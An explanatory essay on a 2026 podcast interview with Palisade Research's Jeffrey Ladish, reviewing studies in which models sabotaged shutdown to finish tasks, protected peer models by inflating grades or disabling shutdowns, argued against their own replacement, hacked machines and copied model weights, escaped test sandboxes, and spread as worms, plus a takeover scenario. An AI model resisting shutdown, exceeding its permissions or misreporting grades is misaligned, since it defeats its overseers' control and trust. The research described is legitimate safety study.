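# Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research on The Cognitive Revolution (May 2026)

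## The interview, its guest, and how Palisade presents its findings

*All Compute Is Food* is an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast with Jeffrey Ladish, the executive director of Palisade Research, an American nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI systems. The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, published it on 24 May 2026. It runs for two hours and 13 minutes. The interview was prompted by a new Palisade study in which language models hacked into other computers and set up copies of a model there. Labenz and Ladish also discuss an older finding that some models interfere with attempts to shut them down, and Ladish's reasons for expecting more serious trouble later.

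The interview opens with about fifteen minutes on shutdown, followed by half an hour on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. It then covers the self-replication study and how Claude Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic, broke out of a closed test environment. After ten minutes of security advice for Labenz, who runs AI agents on his own machines, he and Ladish spend half an hour discussing how a rogue AI might survive and spread. In the last few minutes, Ladish says what he would do about it. The episode's title comes from the discussion of rogue AI, where Ladish suggests that computers would be to such a system roughly what food is to an animal.

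This episode is easy to confuse with *Reward Hacking by Reasoning Models & Loss of Control Scenarios*, the podcast's 2 April 2025 re-release of a conversation that Ladish had recorded with Gus Docker for the Future of Life Institute. The main evidence in that conversation was a study in which Palisade told language models to win against a chess engine. Palisade reported that OpenAI's o1-preview and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 often hacked the game without any hint to do so, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did it only after the researchers told them that normal play would not work.

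### Ladish and Palisade

Ladish came to AI from computer security. He helped build Anthropic's information security programme through his consulting company, Gordian, according to SCAI's *Jeffrey LADISH* (2025), a profile from a Singapore government conference on AI. He has also advised the White House and the US Department of Defense. He studied evolutionary biology as an undergraduate, which is why he often refers to viruses and orchids in his answers.

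Palisade Research says its mission is to help people and institutions avoid "permanent disempowerment by strategic AI agents". Ladish told Docker that Palisade studies which strategic abilities, such as hacking and deception, are emerging in AI systems, and explains its findings to policymakers and the public. Dave Kasten, a former management consultant, leads the policy work from Washington, and Petr Lebedev, who used to write and direct videos for the science channel Veritasium, leads communication with the public.

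Palisade is also open about wanting to change policy. In its December 2025 fundraising appeal, *Help keep AI under human control*, the group complained that the US government has almost no ability to limit AI systems that could escape human control, and offered to help draft proposals. Since Palisade also uses its experiments to argue its case, it is fair to ask how it chooses what to show.

### How the experiments work

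A language model is first trained to predict text. Ladish compares it at this stage to someone who has read every textbook in the world but never done an exercise. The model then gets practice through reinforcement learning. Starting with o1, OpenAI gave its models mathematics and programming problems, had them write out their steps, and rewarded them for correct answers. Training produces a file of learned numbers, called the model's weights. Anyone with the weights and a suitable chip can run the model. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models on servers they control, while other developers, such as the makers of the Qwen models in Palisade's self-replication study, let anyone download theirs.

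An agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so that it can act on a computer and see the results. Ladish explains this using his own laptop, on which he ran shutdown experiments. The weights of o3, a successor to o1, were on OpenAI's servers. The laptop held a short program and a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer inside the real one. The program sent o3 instructions to solve maths problems, a description of a tool for typing commands, and a warning that a notice might come at some point that the machine would shut down. The model replied with text, some of it commands. The laptop ran the commands inside the virtual machine and sent the output back as text, and the model replied again.

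One such command, `whoami`, returns the name of the current user. Others list files or check for an internet connection. In Ladish's set-up, the agent could observe its surroundings only through such commands, so the researchers could read exactly what it saw and everything it did. They had access to only part of what went into its choices. Models write out a "chain of thought" before acting, but Ladish notes that they also draw inferences that never appear in it.

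Researchers can use such a set-up to test capability, meaning whether a model can do something when told to, or propensity, meaning whether it does something without being told to. Ladish stresses that the self-replication study tested capability, since his team instructed the models to hack and to copy themselves. The shutdown experiments tested propensity, since nobody asked the models to interfere with the shutdown.

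The chess study measured propensity in o1-preview, because the model's only instruction was to win. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cheated only after one extra sentence in the prompt nudged it, so its result is closer to a demonstration of ability. Someone who hears only that "AI hacked a chess game" or "AI copied itself" cannot tell whether the researchers tested what a model tends to do or what it can do, and the two give very different grounds for worry.

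### Briefings and "scary demos"

Near the end of the episode, Ladish says politics and messaging are the biggest obstacle to the international arrangements he favours. But he and Labenz spend only a few minutes on how Palisade communicates its message. Most of what the group has disclosed about its methods is in its own publications and in written comments by Ladish and his staff.

Before Labenz asks about any study, Ladish starts by describing a trip to Washington about a year and a half earlier, which would put it near the end of 2024. His team told congressional staff and administration officials that AI agents able to hack on their own, at scale, were coming. They were extrapolating from o1, which OpenAI had trained by trial and error on real programming problems. The gains were large, and nothing prevented more training of the same sort.

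The forecast held up. In September 2025 Palisade Research reported that an agent running o3 had broken into three connected machines on a simulated corporate network and taken data from the best-protected one. In November it reported that GPT-5 had finished 25th in one of the year's hardest hacking competitions, ahead of 93% of the human entrants. By the time of the interview, Ladish could also point to Mythos. Later tests could have refuted the forecast because it was about a measurable skill, whereas claims about what drives a model are much harder to check that way.

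During 2025, Palisade Research went from occasional trips to Washington to a permanent presence there. It says it briefed dozens of policymakers that year, including members of Congress, and that officials valued its explanations of other groups' work as well as its own studies. For example, it explained trend lines from METR, an organisation that tracks how long a task AI systems can complete. In Palisade's experience, many such results had not reached Washington. To reach the general public, it opened a YouTube channel in February 2026, and it has sought audiences as different as those of the SXSW festival in Sydney and Steve Bannon's *War Room*.

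Labenz calls both of the studies he wants to discuss "scary demos" and asks how Ladish sees them. Ladish answers with the robot experiment, in which Palisade put a language model in charge of a small robot dog, added a red button for shutting the dog down, and found that the model sometimes rewrote code so that the button would not work. He calls this a demonstration of an earlier, peer-reviewed result, and says the model treats a task the same way whether it involves a robot or a maths problem. The robot makes the finding "more visceral" because people can picture a machine that will not switch off. Ladish also says that systems of this level pose no threat of escaping control, because a user can cut the connection and OpenAI can shut them down at the data centre. By his own account, then, the robot adds little to the evidence, and its purpose is to reach people whom a script on a laptop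 would not move.

Palisade's earlier work partly supports Labenz's label. In 2023 the group stripped the safety training from one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200. In 2024 it built a system that finds recordings of a named person online and uses them to train a fake voice, and then a browser extension that slants any web page towards a hidden agenda. These projects are alarming, but they concern people misusing AI, while Palisade says it worries about AI acting on its own. Its work in 2025 and 2026 addresses that worry much more directly.

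Palisade's staff say they now look for results that current models can produce, that bear on a step in their argument about AI takeover, and that strike people outside the field, rather than for whatever is frightening. In 2025 they held about 65 test sessions with small groups of paid participants to find out where their explanations failed. In one exercise, the group thinks about a simple cipher for a minute or two and then watches DeepSeek R1 work through it, hypothesis by hypothesis. An earlier version with a graduate-level maths problem failed because participants could not follow it. After the cipher exercise, participants were usually more surprised than afraid, and they mostly stopped objecting that AI cannot be creative.

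Critics have objected that one can roughly guess Palisade's results from its opinions. The reply from inside Palisade is that researchers convinced that cigarettes cause cancer can still do sound work if they report negative results and do not overstate positive ones. That seems right but incomplete. Palisade also publishes transcripts and code, which Labenz praises and which have allowed sceptics to examine its experiments. This openness protects against misreported results but helps less against a skewed choice of what to investigate.

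### "Just unplug it"

Ladish himself raises a layperson's objection. Tristan Harris, a technology industry critic whom Palisade regularly briefs before media appearances, went on Jon Stewart's television show to talk about misbehaving models. As Ladish retells it, Stewart asked how dangerous a thing can be if you can kill it by unplugging its brain.

Ladish first says "Fair enough," then replies that the objection assumes you know where the plug is. If an AI were better than any human at hacking, it might be running somewhere nobody had found, or on a million computers at once, and stopping it might mean shutting down the internet. He says this is "maybe doable" and calls the prospect terrifying.

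The reply is conditional. Stewart is correct about the systems in Palisade's shutdown experiments, as Ladish had acknowledged an hour and a half earlier in the same conversation. The demonstration in which a robot dog disables its own off switch raises Stewart's question but doesn't resolve it, because the dog's "brain" is on a company's server with a known address. The self-replication study is relevant to the answer because it tests whether a model could copy itself elsewhere. An audience that sees only the robot dog, the more vivid of the two demonstrations, misses the part of the argument Stewart was asking about.

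### Existence proofs

Ladish himself has described the main difficulty with Palisade's method, in a written comment that came out of a dispute over the shutdown results. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda had re-run the experiment with clearer instructions and concluded, in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, that the models' behaviour depended so much on the wording that the set-up was poor evidence of a wish to survive. Ladish disputed some of what readers took from this, but he conceded more broadly that experiments like his produce existence proofs, which establish that a behaviour can occur. He wrote that such proofs are useful but not enough, and that researchers do not know how to get from them to explaining why a behaviour occurs or under what conditions.

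Ladish reasons that, among the vast number of possible prompts and test environments, some prompts will make any given bad behaviour vanish. A critic who finds one has therefore not shown much. But he also expects that a determined experimenter could draw out almost any behaviour up to some level of complexity, including behaviour that developers have trained against. The effort behind a demonstration is therefore part of the evidence, because a behaviour that appears at once is probably common in situations like the one tested, whereas one found after ten thousand attempts may be an anomaly.

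Ladish says Palisade found shutdown resistance in about the second thing it tried. That is a strong point in the result's favour, but he accepts that outsiders have had no way of knowing it and that their scepticism is reasonable. To check it, they would need a record of the set-ups Palisade tried and dropped, as well as the transcripts of the runs it reported. Labenz is impatient with complaints about prompts. He argues that with billions of people typing, someone will write any prompt that could be written. This is a good reason not to dismiss rare behaviour, but it doesn't help estimate how rare the behaviour is or explain what causes it.

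News coverage tends to supply the missing cause. The headline of Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* continued, "they might be developing a new 'survival drive,' study claims". Ladish says that Palisade never offered an overall survival motive as its explanation. Further down, the article quotes the explanation the researchers thought most likely, which was that reinforcement learning had taught some models to put finishing a task ahead of following instructions. Palisade had listed survival behaviour among the possible factors but said it could not be the full explanation. Readers who saw only the headline would have come away with the explanation that Palisade favoured less.

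Something similar happened at a House hearing, where Representative Scott Perry cited Palisade's findings and said that the AI had sometimes chosen "to further its goals" over those of the people who wrote the code. Palisade Research quotes his remarks. In both the chess and shutdown experiments, the models' goal was a task that Palisade's researchers had given them.

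## Models that resisted being shut down, and the dispute over why

In its main shutdown study, from 2025, Palisade gave 13 leading models the kind of maths exercise that Ladish ran on his laptop. Each model requested the problems one at a time, and partway through it received a notice that its next request would trigger a shutdown. A model that allowed the shutdown could not finish the list. Palisade counted a run as resistance if the model prevented the shutdown and then answered more problems.

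The philosopher Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs when they had no instruction to allow it. When Palisade told the models to allow the shutdown, GPT-5's rate fell to 0% and o3's to 2%, but Grok 4 still resisted in 72% of runs. Grok 4's rate fell only to 67% when Palisade added that the instruction applied even if the task was unfinished. It fell to 2% when a line said that the instruction "should take priority over literally any other instruction."

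Live Science quoted that last wording and then reported that Grok 4's resistance rose from 93% to 97%. The 97% comes from a different condition, so the two accounts don't conflict. Ukrainian News' *Grok is the most stubborn. AI sabotages shutdown to complete tasks* gives 92.6% for Grok 4 with no instruction, 72% with one, and 97% when Palisade put the instruction in the system prompt, the standing text that a developer places ahead of a user's messages. Developers normally put rules there that are meant to outrank the user's requests. Stricter wording therefore did reduce resistance, and the increase came from the instruction's placement. It is unclear why putting the instruction in the system prompt raised resistance, but Grok 4 may have given more weight to the message that contained the task.

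Most of the other models resisted much less. Ukrainian News reports that eight of the 13 prevented the shutdown at least once in 1,000 attempts without an instruction, and that Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4 and Grok 3 usually allowed it.

### The Google DeepMind test

Rajamanoharan and Nanda, who work on interpretability at Google DeepMind, published their version of the experiment in July 2025. They reconstructed the set-up from Palisade's transcripts and ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each condition. Without advance warning, Gemini complied at once in 7% of runs. When the researchers warned it that a shutdown notice might come and that it must comply, the figure rose to 84%. When they added that allowing the shutdown took precedence over all other instructions, it reached 100%.

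They then told Gemini that its operators would also wipe it and replace it with a newer model. If it had a drive to survive, this should have made it resist shutdown, but compliance stayed at 100%. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini never tried to avoid shutdown under either of the clearer instructions, in 500 runs each.

These figures are not directly comparable with Palisade's. Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted anything other than immediately requesting the next problem as non-compliance, whereas Palisade counted only successful interference. A model that first looked around or tried to hand in its answers early would fail DeepMind's test, so 7% compliance does not mean that the model sabotaged the shutdown in the other 93% of runs. The stricter measure makes the 100% compliance figure more impressive, because even hesitating would have counted as a failure.

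The clearer instructions gave the shutdown precedence, but they also told Gemini to keep requesting problems, because it had sometimes stopped doing so, apparently as an attempt to comply. Part of the improvement over 84% may therefore come from explaining how to comply rather than from giving the shutdown precedence.

Gemini's written reasoning gives some idea of why it failed to comply in the other runs. In each of them, it wrote that it had to find a way to finish the task, or at least save its progress. It also raised the possibility that the shutdown was part of the real challenge in 33% of the non-compliant runs without a warning and 89% of those with one, though there were far fewer with the warning, about 160. One of the researchers later compared the situation to an escape room, where a player who hears that taking the key will end the game early may well conclude that the announcement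 is part of the puzzle.

### Survival, confusion or a drive to finish

A model with a survival drive, meaning a preference for continuing to exist for its own sake, should resist shutdown whether or not it has work left to do, and should resist harder when the shutdown is permanent. The DeepMind results go against both predictions. The threat of replacement made no difference, and when the researchers sent the shutdown instruction only after the models had submitted their answers, Gemini, o3 and o4-mini complied every time. Rajamanoharan and Nanda accept that a mild preference for survival could still exist underneath a stronger tendency to follow instructions, but they argue that this experiment is too noisy to detect it.

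Ambiguous instructions and what Ladish calls a task-completion drive are harder to tell apart as explanations, because on either account the resistance should stop once the task is done. If ambiguity is to blame, the model is trying to do what its user wants but cannot tell which of two instructions matters more, so clarifying them should end the resistance. Ladish thinks training leads models to carry on even when they know they should stop. If so, some resistance should remain even when instructions are perfectly clear, and models should also override other restrictions that keep them from finishing.

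Grok 4 is the best evidence for Ladish's account. It resisted shutdown two times out of three even when told to allow it with the task unfinished, an instruction that leaves little room for misunderstanding. But adding one more sentence about priority nearly eliminated the resistance, which suggests that the drive, if it is one, was not very robust.

On The Cognitive Revolution, Ladish complains that DeepMind tested only survival and confusion as explanations and left out the one Palisade thought most likely. That is only partly fair, since Rajamanoharan and Nanda did attribute Gemini's behaviour to a misguided attempt to complete what it saw as its main goal. The main disagreement is over whether the models understood that the user wanted them to shut down. Ladish thinks they usually did and carried on anyway, though he says he would change his mind if they turned out to be merely confused.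 Labenz agrees, because in his own daily use models almost never misread an instruction that badly. Gemini's references to puzzles suggest a subtler kind of confusion, in which a model understands every word of the instruction but believes that the person who set the test wants it to find a way round it.

Ladish also says that Palisade tried DeepMind's exact prompts and that some models still resisted. He doesn't name the models or give a rate. His claim doesn't necessarily contradict DeepMind's results, because Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested only three models, and Grok 4 was not among them. Zero cases in 500 runs is also compatible with a true rate of about half a percent, and they said that a larger sample might turn up a few cases. Without a rate from Ladish, one can't tell whether the resistance he describes was rare or about as frequent as Grok 4's 67%.

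His main example is o3, which he says "really wants to get tasks done" and which sometimes ignored an explicit instruction to allow shutdown. That is accurate, but o3 resisted in only 2% of runs with the instruction, compared with at least 88% without it. For GPT-5, a later model from the same company, the rate with the instruction was 0%. This makes o3 a poor example of a model that ignores clear orders, though a good one of a model that resists when nobody has told it not to. Grok 4 would have been a stronger example for Ladish's case, but he doesn't mention it in this part of the conversation.

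### Is resisting for the sake of a task bad enough?

A commenter on the DeepMind post thought the argument over survival drives missed what was interesting about the experiment. Worry about advanced AI has long been based on instrumental convergence, the idea that some intermediate aims, such as staying switched on, are useful for almost any goal. A model that avoids shutdown to finish some maths problems is already pursuing such an aim. The commenter argued that an instruction can suppress this behaviour in one case, but that nobody can list in a prompt every unwanted step a capable system might find useful.

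Nanda replied by distinguishing two versions of the idea. In the narrow version, a model resists shutdown because shutdown would prevent it from completing a particular task it was given. In the general version, training has left the model inclined to preserve itself in any situation. Nanda thought that narrow reasoning and instruction-following explained everything in the experiment, and that it therefore provided no further evidence of the general version. He considers the narrow problem very solvable, and is frightened instead by models with long-term, unbounded goals that nobody gave them.

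The commenter answered that the goal doesn't need to persist, because a system that concludes anew in every session that it should stay on would be about as dangerous as one with a permanent goal of staying on. Nanda called this a crux. He argued that if developers can control a model's goals in each session, they can also give it constraints that override those goals.

Another reader asked whether a generic line telling the model that its real goal was to obey the user's intent would have stopped the resistance. Nanda thought not, because the model could not know the user's intent in such a strange situation. Nanda seems to concede much of the commenter's original complaint here, because developers must still list cases if a constraint works only when its author has foreseen the particular conflict.

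### Tests on other tasks

Ladish says that o3 would also ignore other conditions on a task. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tested ten newer models for similar behavior on seven workplace computing tasks. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut that the rules usually prohibited, such as taking credits from another team's budget or disabling a shutdown control. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%.

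The biggest factor was whether the model could finish the task honestly. Blocking the official route raised the number of shortcuts from 4 in 210 runs to 37 in 210. Vague rules raised the rate by about five percentage points, so ambiguity had some effect. Neither telling the model that the task was critical nor using an existential framing made a difference. In most of the shortcut cases, the model tried the official route and opened the relevant rules before breaking them.

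That pattern fits a task-completion drive fairly well. But the behaviour varied widely between models. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 for none. In one task where the official route was blocked, GPT-5.5 reported that it was 500 credits short and left the job unfinished. A company can evidently train a capable agent that stops when it should, at least on tasks this short.

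*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026), an article in Fortune, describes a related finding that Google DeepMind published in March 2026. Models in earlier experiments had used blackmail and other covert means to avoid shutdown. DeepMind attributed this largely to prompts that stressed the importance of achieving the goal. Without such language, the risk fell to almost nothing, and companies almost never use it in their own prompts. This seems to conflict with the finding by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues that raising the stakes had no effect. The results may differ because their high-stakes runs left the honest route open, so a model under pressure to succeed could do so without breaking any rules.

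In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) found evidence for something closer to self-interest. They asked 23 models whether a company should replace its current AI system with one that scored slightly better on benchmarks. Each model answered every question twice, once in the role of the current system and once in the role of the proposed replacement. Thirteen models argued against the upgrade as the current system but for it as the replacement in more than 40% of the 1,000 scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 3.5%.

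The models were only giving advice, each from the role the researchers had assigned it. A model playing an interested party would produce the same pattern even without a survival drive. More reasoning also generally reduced the bias, which counts against a deep-seated drive. One of the Qwen models reversed itself in 77% of scenarios, while a version trained to reason at length did so in 33%.

### Models that protect other models

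Yujin Potter, Dawn Song and colleagues found a behaviour that fits none of the three explanations well. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), they gave a model a routine job, such as grading another AI system's work or managing files on a server. Doing the job properly would lead to the other system's shutdown or deletion. Nobody asked the model to protect the other system, but all eight models they tested sometimes did, for example by inflating grades or disabling the shutdown. Kahn reports that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown in 99.7% of trials when the records showed a good working relationship. Claude Haiku 4.5 instead tended to refuse the job openly and call it unethical.

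A strong drive to complete tasks doesn't explain the behaviour, because a model with that drive should give the bad grade and move on. A survival drive doesn't explain it either, because the model doing the grading is not the one at risk. DeepMind's March finding also can't account for it, since Song told Kahn that her prompts did not stress the importance of the task. She says her team does not know the cause, but the possibilities they list include role-playing, imitation of patterns in training data, and safety training that has given models too broad an idea of harm.

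*Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, a replication on five of the models, found the same tendency to favour trusted peers in most scenarios, although Gemini 3 Flash's rates differed from the original by more than 20 percentage points. The replication also tested four models with a human employee who would lose their job in place of the AI peer. These models protected the human about as much as the AI, so special loyalty among AI systems is an unlikely explanation, and an overextended concern about harm is more plausible. The replication also gives some support to Ladish's view that models understand what they are doing. When Kimi K2.5 copied a peer's weights against its instructions, it acknowledged the conflict in its reasoning and offered a justification in 99% of cases, according to another model that classified the transcripts.

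Models also resisted their own shutdown more often when a peer was present. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its shutdown mechanism in 1% of trials when alone and 31% when it knew of a peer. Yang, in *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, found increases from 1% to 43% in GPT-4o and from 2% to 83% in Gemini 3 Flash. The low rates without a peer are consistent with Ladish's claim that current models have no consistent survival drive. But testing a model alone could badly underestimate how often it resists shutdown in a group, and companies increasingly deploy agents in groups.

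### From maths problems to catastrophe

Thorstad asks what this implies about the case people fear, in which an AI system is about to cause an existential catastrophe and refuses to stop. He breaks the argument into three claims. The first is that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations. The second is that some future systems probably will too, unless developers intervene substantially. The third is that some future systems will therefore probably resist when their actions would lead to catastrophe. He doesn't expect opponents to dispute the first two claims, but he rejects the move to the third and gives four reasons why Palisade's study does not support it.

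Thorstad says the models would have caused no harm whether they kept solving maths problems or stopped. He adds that this was one study of one task, that the problem was largely with Grok 4, which already had a poor safety reputation, and that DeepMind's clearer instructions removed the resistance in the models it tested.

Palisade also tested a robot dog patrolling a room, a task quite different from arithmetic, which weakens his objection about the single task. In Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, the model controlling the dog acted to prevent the shutdown in 3 of 10 physical trials and 52 of 100 simulated ones. Explicit instructions reduced the behaviour but did not eliminate it in simulation. Ten physical trials are too few to estimate the rate with much confidence. Thorstad is right that Grok 4 stands out once there is an instruction, but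 DeepMind did not include Grok 4 in its test, so the test offers no reassurance about that model.

Thorstad uses his dog to explain why the absence of harm is a more serious gap. The dog would rather eat something disgusting than not, but drops it when told to. An agent's preferences when left alone are a poor guide to its preferences after a request. This matters for the resistance rates of 88% to 95% in o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, which come from runs where nobody had asked the model to accept the shutdown. An urgent request to stop also gives a system reason to think that continuing could be disastrous, and a system that cares at all about human welfare should then want to stop. Thorstad makes a similar reply to the general argument from instrumental convergence. Staying on may serve one of a system's goals, but if the system also values people's wishes, it may lose more than it gains by resisting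 them.

All this assumes that the system gives enough weight to people's wishes, and Ladish doubts that models trained hard to finish tasks do. Grok 4 ignored an explicit request in 72% of runs, but the request came with no reason, and ignoring it hurt no one. A better test of Thorstad's argument would be to tell the model that carrying on will injure somebody and see whether it still finishes the maths.

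## Models that copied themselves by hacking, and what a rogue AI would need

Every model in the shutdown experiments ran on a machine that somebody could switch off. The study that prompted the interview, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, published by Palisade on 7 May 2026), tested whether a model could get onto other machines. The researchers told models to break into a second computer and set up a working copy of a language model there. In some runs, the copy then had to do the same to a third computer. This was a capability test, so it gives no evidence on whether models would do any of this unasked.

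Earlier experiments had given the model a login to the second machine. Ladish thinks those were useful tests of whether a model can do a system administrator's job, but he is more interested in whether it can get in where it isn't supposed to. Each of Palisade's targets had one deliberate security flaw, which the model had to find for itself. Ladish says the team gave the models the target's address "and that's it", though the prompt also set out the main stages of the job. Labenz guesses that the flaws were of medium difficulty, but the paper rates their difficulty as low and says the targets had no other defences.

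The Qwen models copied their own weights. The Claude and GPT models had no access to theirs, so they installed Qwen's instead, as Min explains in *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines*. Palisade counted a run as a success if the new copy answered a query.

| Model | Success, leaving out refusals | Success, all runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 (7%) |
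| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 (27%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 (15%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (72%) |

Leaving out refusals makes sense in a test of ability, and Air and colleagues found that rewording the request could get around them. But it makes GPT-5.4's results look better, because the model refused more than half the time. Qwen3.5-122B's success rate fell from 19% on the first target to 9% on the second and 6% on the third, so the paper gives its range as 6% to 19%. For the later targets, the researchers started each run from a saved copy that had already worked.

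They also ran one chain without such help. Starting from a single prompt in Canada, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself to machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the researchers then stopped it. They had set up each machine so that it could find the next one. If every step succeeded a third of the time, as in the main experiment, a model would complete three in a row about once in 27 tries. The chain therefore shows that a model can copy itself this way, but not that it usually would.

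### What "6 to 81 percent" compares

The most repeated finding is that the success rate rose from 6% to 81% in a year. These figures compare two Claude models. Opus 4, from May 2025, succeeded in 2 of 36 runs (6%), and Opus 4.6, from February 2026, reached 81%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* attributes the rise more broadly to "frontier models", meaning the most advanced ones generally. Most of the rise came in the last three months, since Opus 4.5, from November 2025, succeeded in only 16% of runs. OpenAI's models rose from 0% to 33%, and GPT-5.1 still had no successes in 85 runs.

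Opus 4 took full control of the target in all 36 of its runs but copied the weights to it in only eight. Opus 4.5 also broke in every time and usually copied the weights, but it mostly failed to get the copy to answer. Since even Opus 4, the oldest Claude model tested, could already hack targets this easy, the increase came almost entirely from improvement at moving a very large model and getting it running on an unfamiliar machine.

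According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic no longer includes self-replication among the thresholds that trigger its stricter safeguards, and OpenAI no longer makes a model's release depend on it.

### Planted flaws and real systems

Ladish told the Guardian that a rogue AI may soon be impossible to stop, because it could take its own weights and copy itself onto thousands of computers. Landymore's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* also reports the reaction of Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist. O'Reilly thought the study was probably the first of its kind and worth doing, but compared the test environments to "soft jelly". He expected much less alarming results on a company network with even medium monitoring.

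Ladish's statement to the Guardian also went further than what the study tested. RepliBench, a set of tests by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, divides self-replication into obtaining resources, getting hold of the model's weights, setting up on new machines, and staying there for a long time. Palisade mainly tested whether models could set up on new machines. No Claude or GPT model had to steal its own weights from the company that guards them, and anyone can download Qwen's. Ladish is more careful in the interview, where he says stealing the weights would be significantly harder than breaking out of a test environment, and that models probably can't do it yet.

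Labenz answers the complaint about planted flaws by citing Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had asked the model to try to break out of a sandbox, a closed test computer, and it got out, reached the internet and sent a message to a researcher. Ladish says it escaped from the environment where Anthropic hosts its models, but according to his own paper, it escaped from a sandbox and copied no weights.

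Better evidence came after the interview, when Anthropic disclosed, between 30 July and 9 September 2026, four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) judged the models' behaviour misaligned because they discounted signs that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment.

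AInauten's *Anthropic says three Claude models reached real-world systems during cyber tests* reports that the company had searched more than 141,000 test runs. Counting only the runs with a working internet connection would give a fairer incident rate than counting all of them, which makes such incidents seem very rare. The British government's AI Security Institute had a similar accident in July while testing models with their safety filters off. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes its report, which counts 19 cases of unauthorized action on the live internet across 122 attempts at two challenges. Those attacks failed, and the institute knows of no harm.

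These incidents weaken O'Reilly's objection, since nobody had planted flaws in the outside systems that Claude entered. They don't support the rest of Ladish's statement, because the models were doing an assigned task and Anthropic described no copying of weights. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) calls "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that suits headlines and hides the real issues. The word does suggest that a model has abandoned its instructions, when these models went too far in following them.

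### Traffic, chips and "all compute is food"

O'Reilly also objects that the copying would be noisy. He says an intruder that sends 100 gigabytes through a company's network each time it takes a machine is like someone walking through a china shop "swinging around a ball and chain". Qwen3.5-122B's weights are about 119 gigabytes. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence goes further, saying that a model as powerful as Mythos could not currently replicate at all because it needs too much hardware. He worries more about criminals who use AI agents to speed up the attacks they already make.

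Air and colleagues reply that firms running AI systems routinely move files of this size. They add that each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to set up, while the median company takes ten days to detect an intruder. The first point is a good one, since a server able to run Qwen probably belongs to somebody who handles large models. The ten-day figure is less convincing because it covers all kinds of intrusions, including ones much harder to notice than a model copying itself.

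The hardest objection to answer is that most computers on the internet lack the chips to run a capable model. Ladish calls this a significant limitation but still sees reason to worry. He says there are millions of suitable chips in the world, so a rogue model would have to search for them, and it could look for people who already have access to such machines. He wants cloud companies to watch for this and to know who their customers are, which would also help against human hackers. His team did not test the search, and its paper says that finding machines that are both suitable and vulnerable is probably the main bottleneck.

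Ladish also expects more machines to become suitable, which is what he means by "all compute is food". He compares this to our ancestors, who could digest few of the things around them until they learned to use tools and fire. An AI system can do little today with an ordinary processor, but a smarter one might make a smaller version of itself or spread its work over many weak machines. He imagines a rogue model on Labenz's Mac mini, a small desktop computer, where it replaces the program Labenz is running with a more efficient one. Labenz notices no difference, and the model uses the spare capacity for itself.

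Some of this was only an analogy at the time but has since been tested in experiments. In June 2026, researchers writing on the cleverhans site described an AI worm, a program that spreads from computer to computer. Its copies on weak machines sent their reasoning work to captured machines with better chips. In October, Zhou and Freeman (2026) reported tests at Anthropic on cheap household electronics in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*. They split a version of Google's Gemma 4 across 15 Android television boxes costing about $55 each. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, no single box had enough memory for the model, but together they ran it slowly.

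In a separate test, Anthropic set up eight cloud computers to behave like Android devices and planted a worm on one of them. GLM-5.2, a larger Chinese model, reached all eight in four of five trials. Smaller models managed single steps but couldn't combine them. Zhou and Freeman predict that small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. They expect such a worm to spread slowly, doubling every few days, but to be hard to remove because there would be no central place to switch it off.

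Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, replied that the experiment "was engineered to succeed" and still did not support its headline. He pointed out that Anthropic's software had launched the models, that the models had been told to spread, and that the target machines required no login. He is right that the result is incomplete, because the model that ran on the television boxes did not spread and the one that did was too big to run on them. But Anthropic had presented spreading on such devices as a forecast, and the test on the boxes does undercut the assumption that a model needs a data centre to run.

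### Two routes to lasting control

A model that nobody could remove would still depend on people to run the power stations and make the chips. Ladish says AI could hold power permanently only if it managed its entire supply chain, from the mines to the chip factories, or got humans to do that work for it. In both cases it would also have to be able to stop people from interfering.

Running the supply chain would take robots that can build more robots and more factories. Ladish points out that companies already want to build these and Elon Musk plans to, so a rogue AI wouldn't have to start the process. He says that once AI could manage all the world's physical infrastructure, killing everyone would be comparatively easy.

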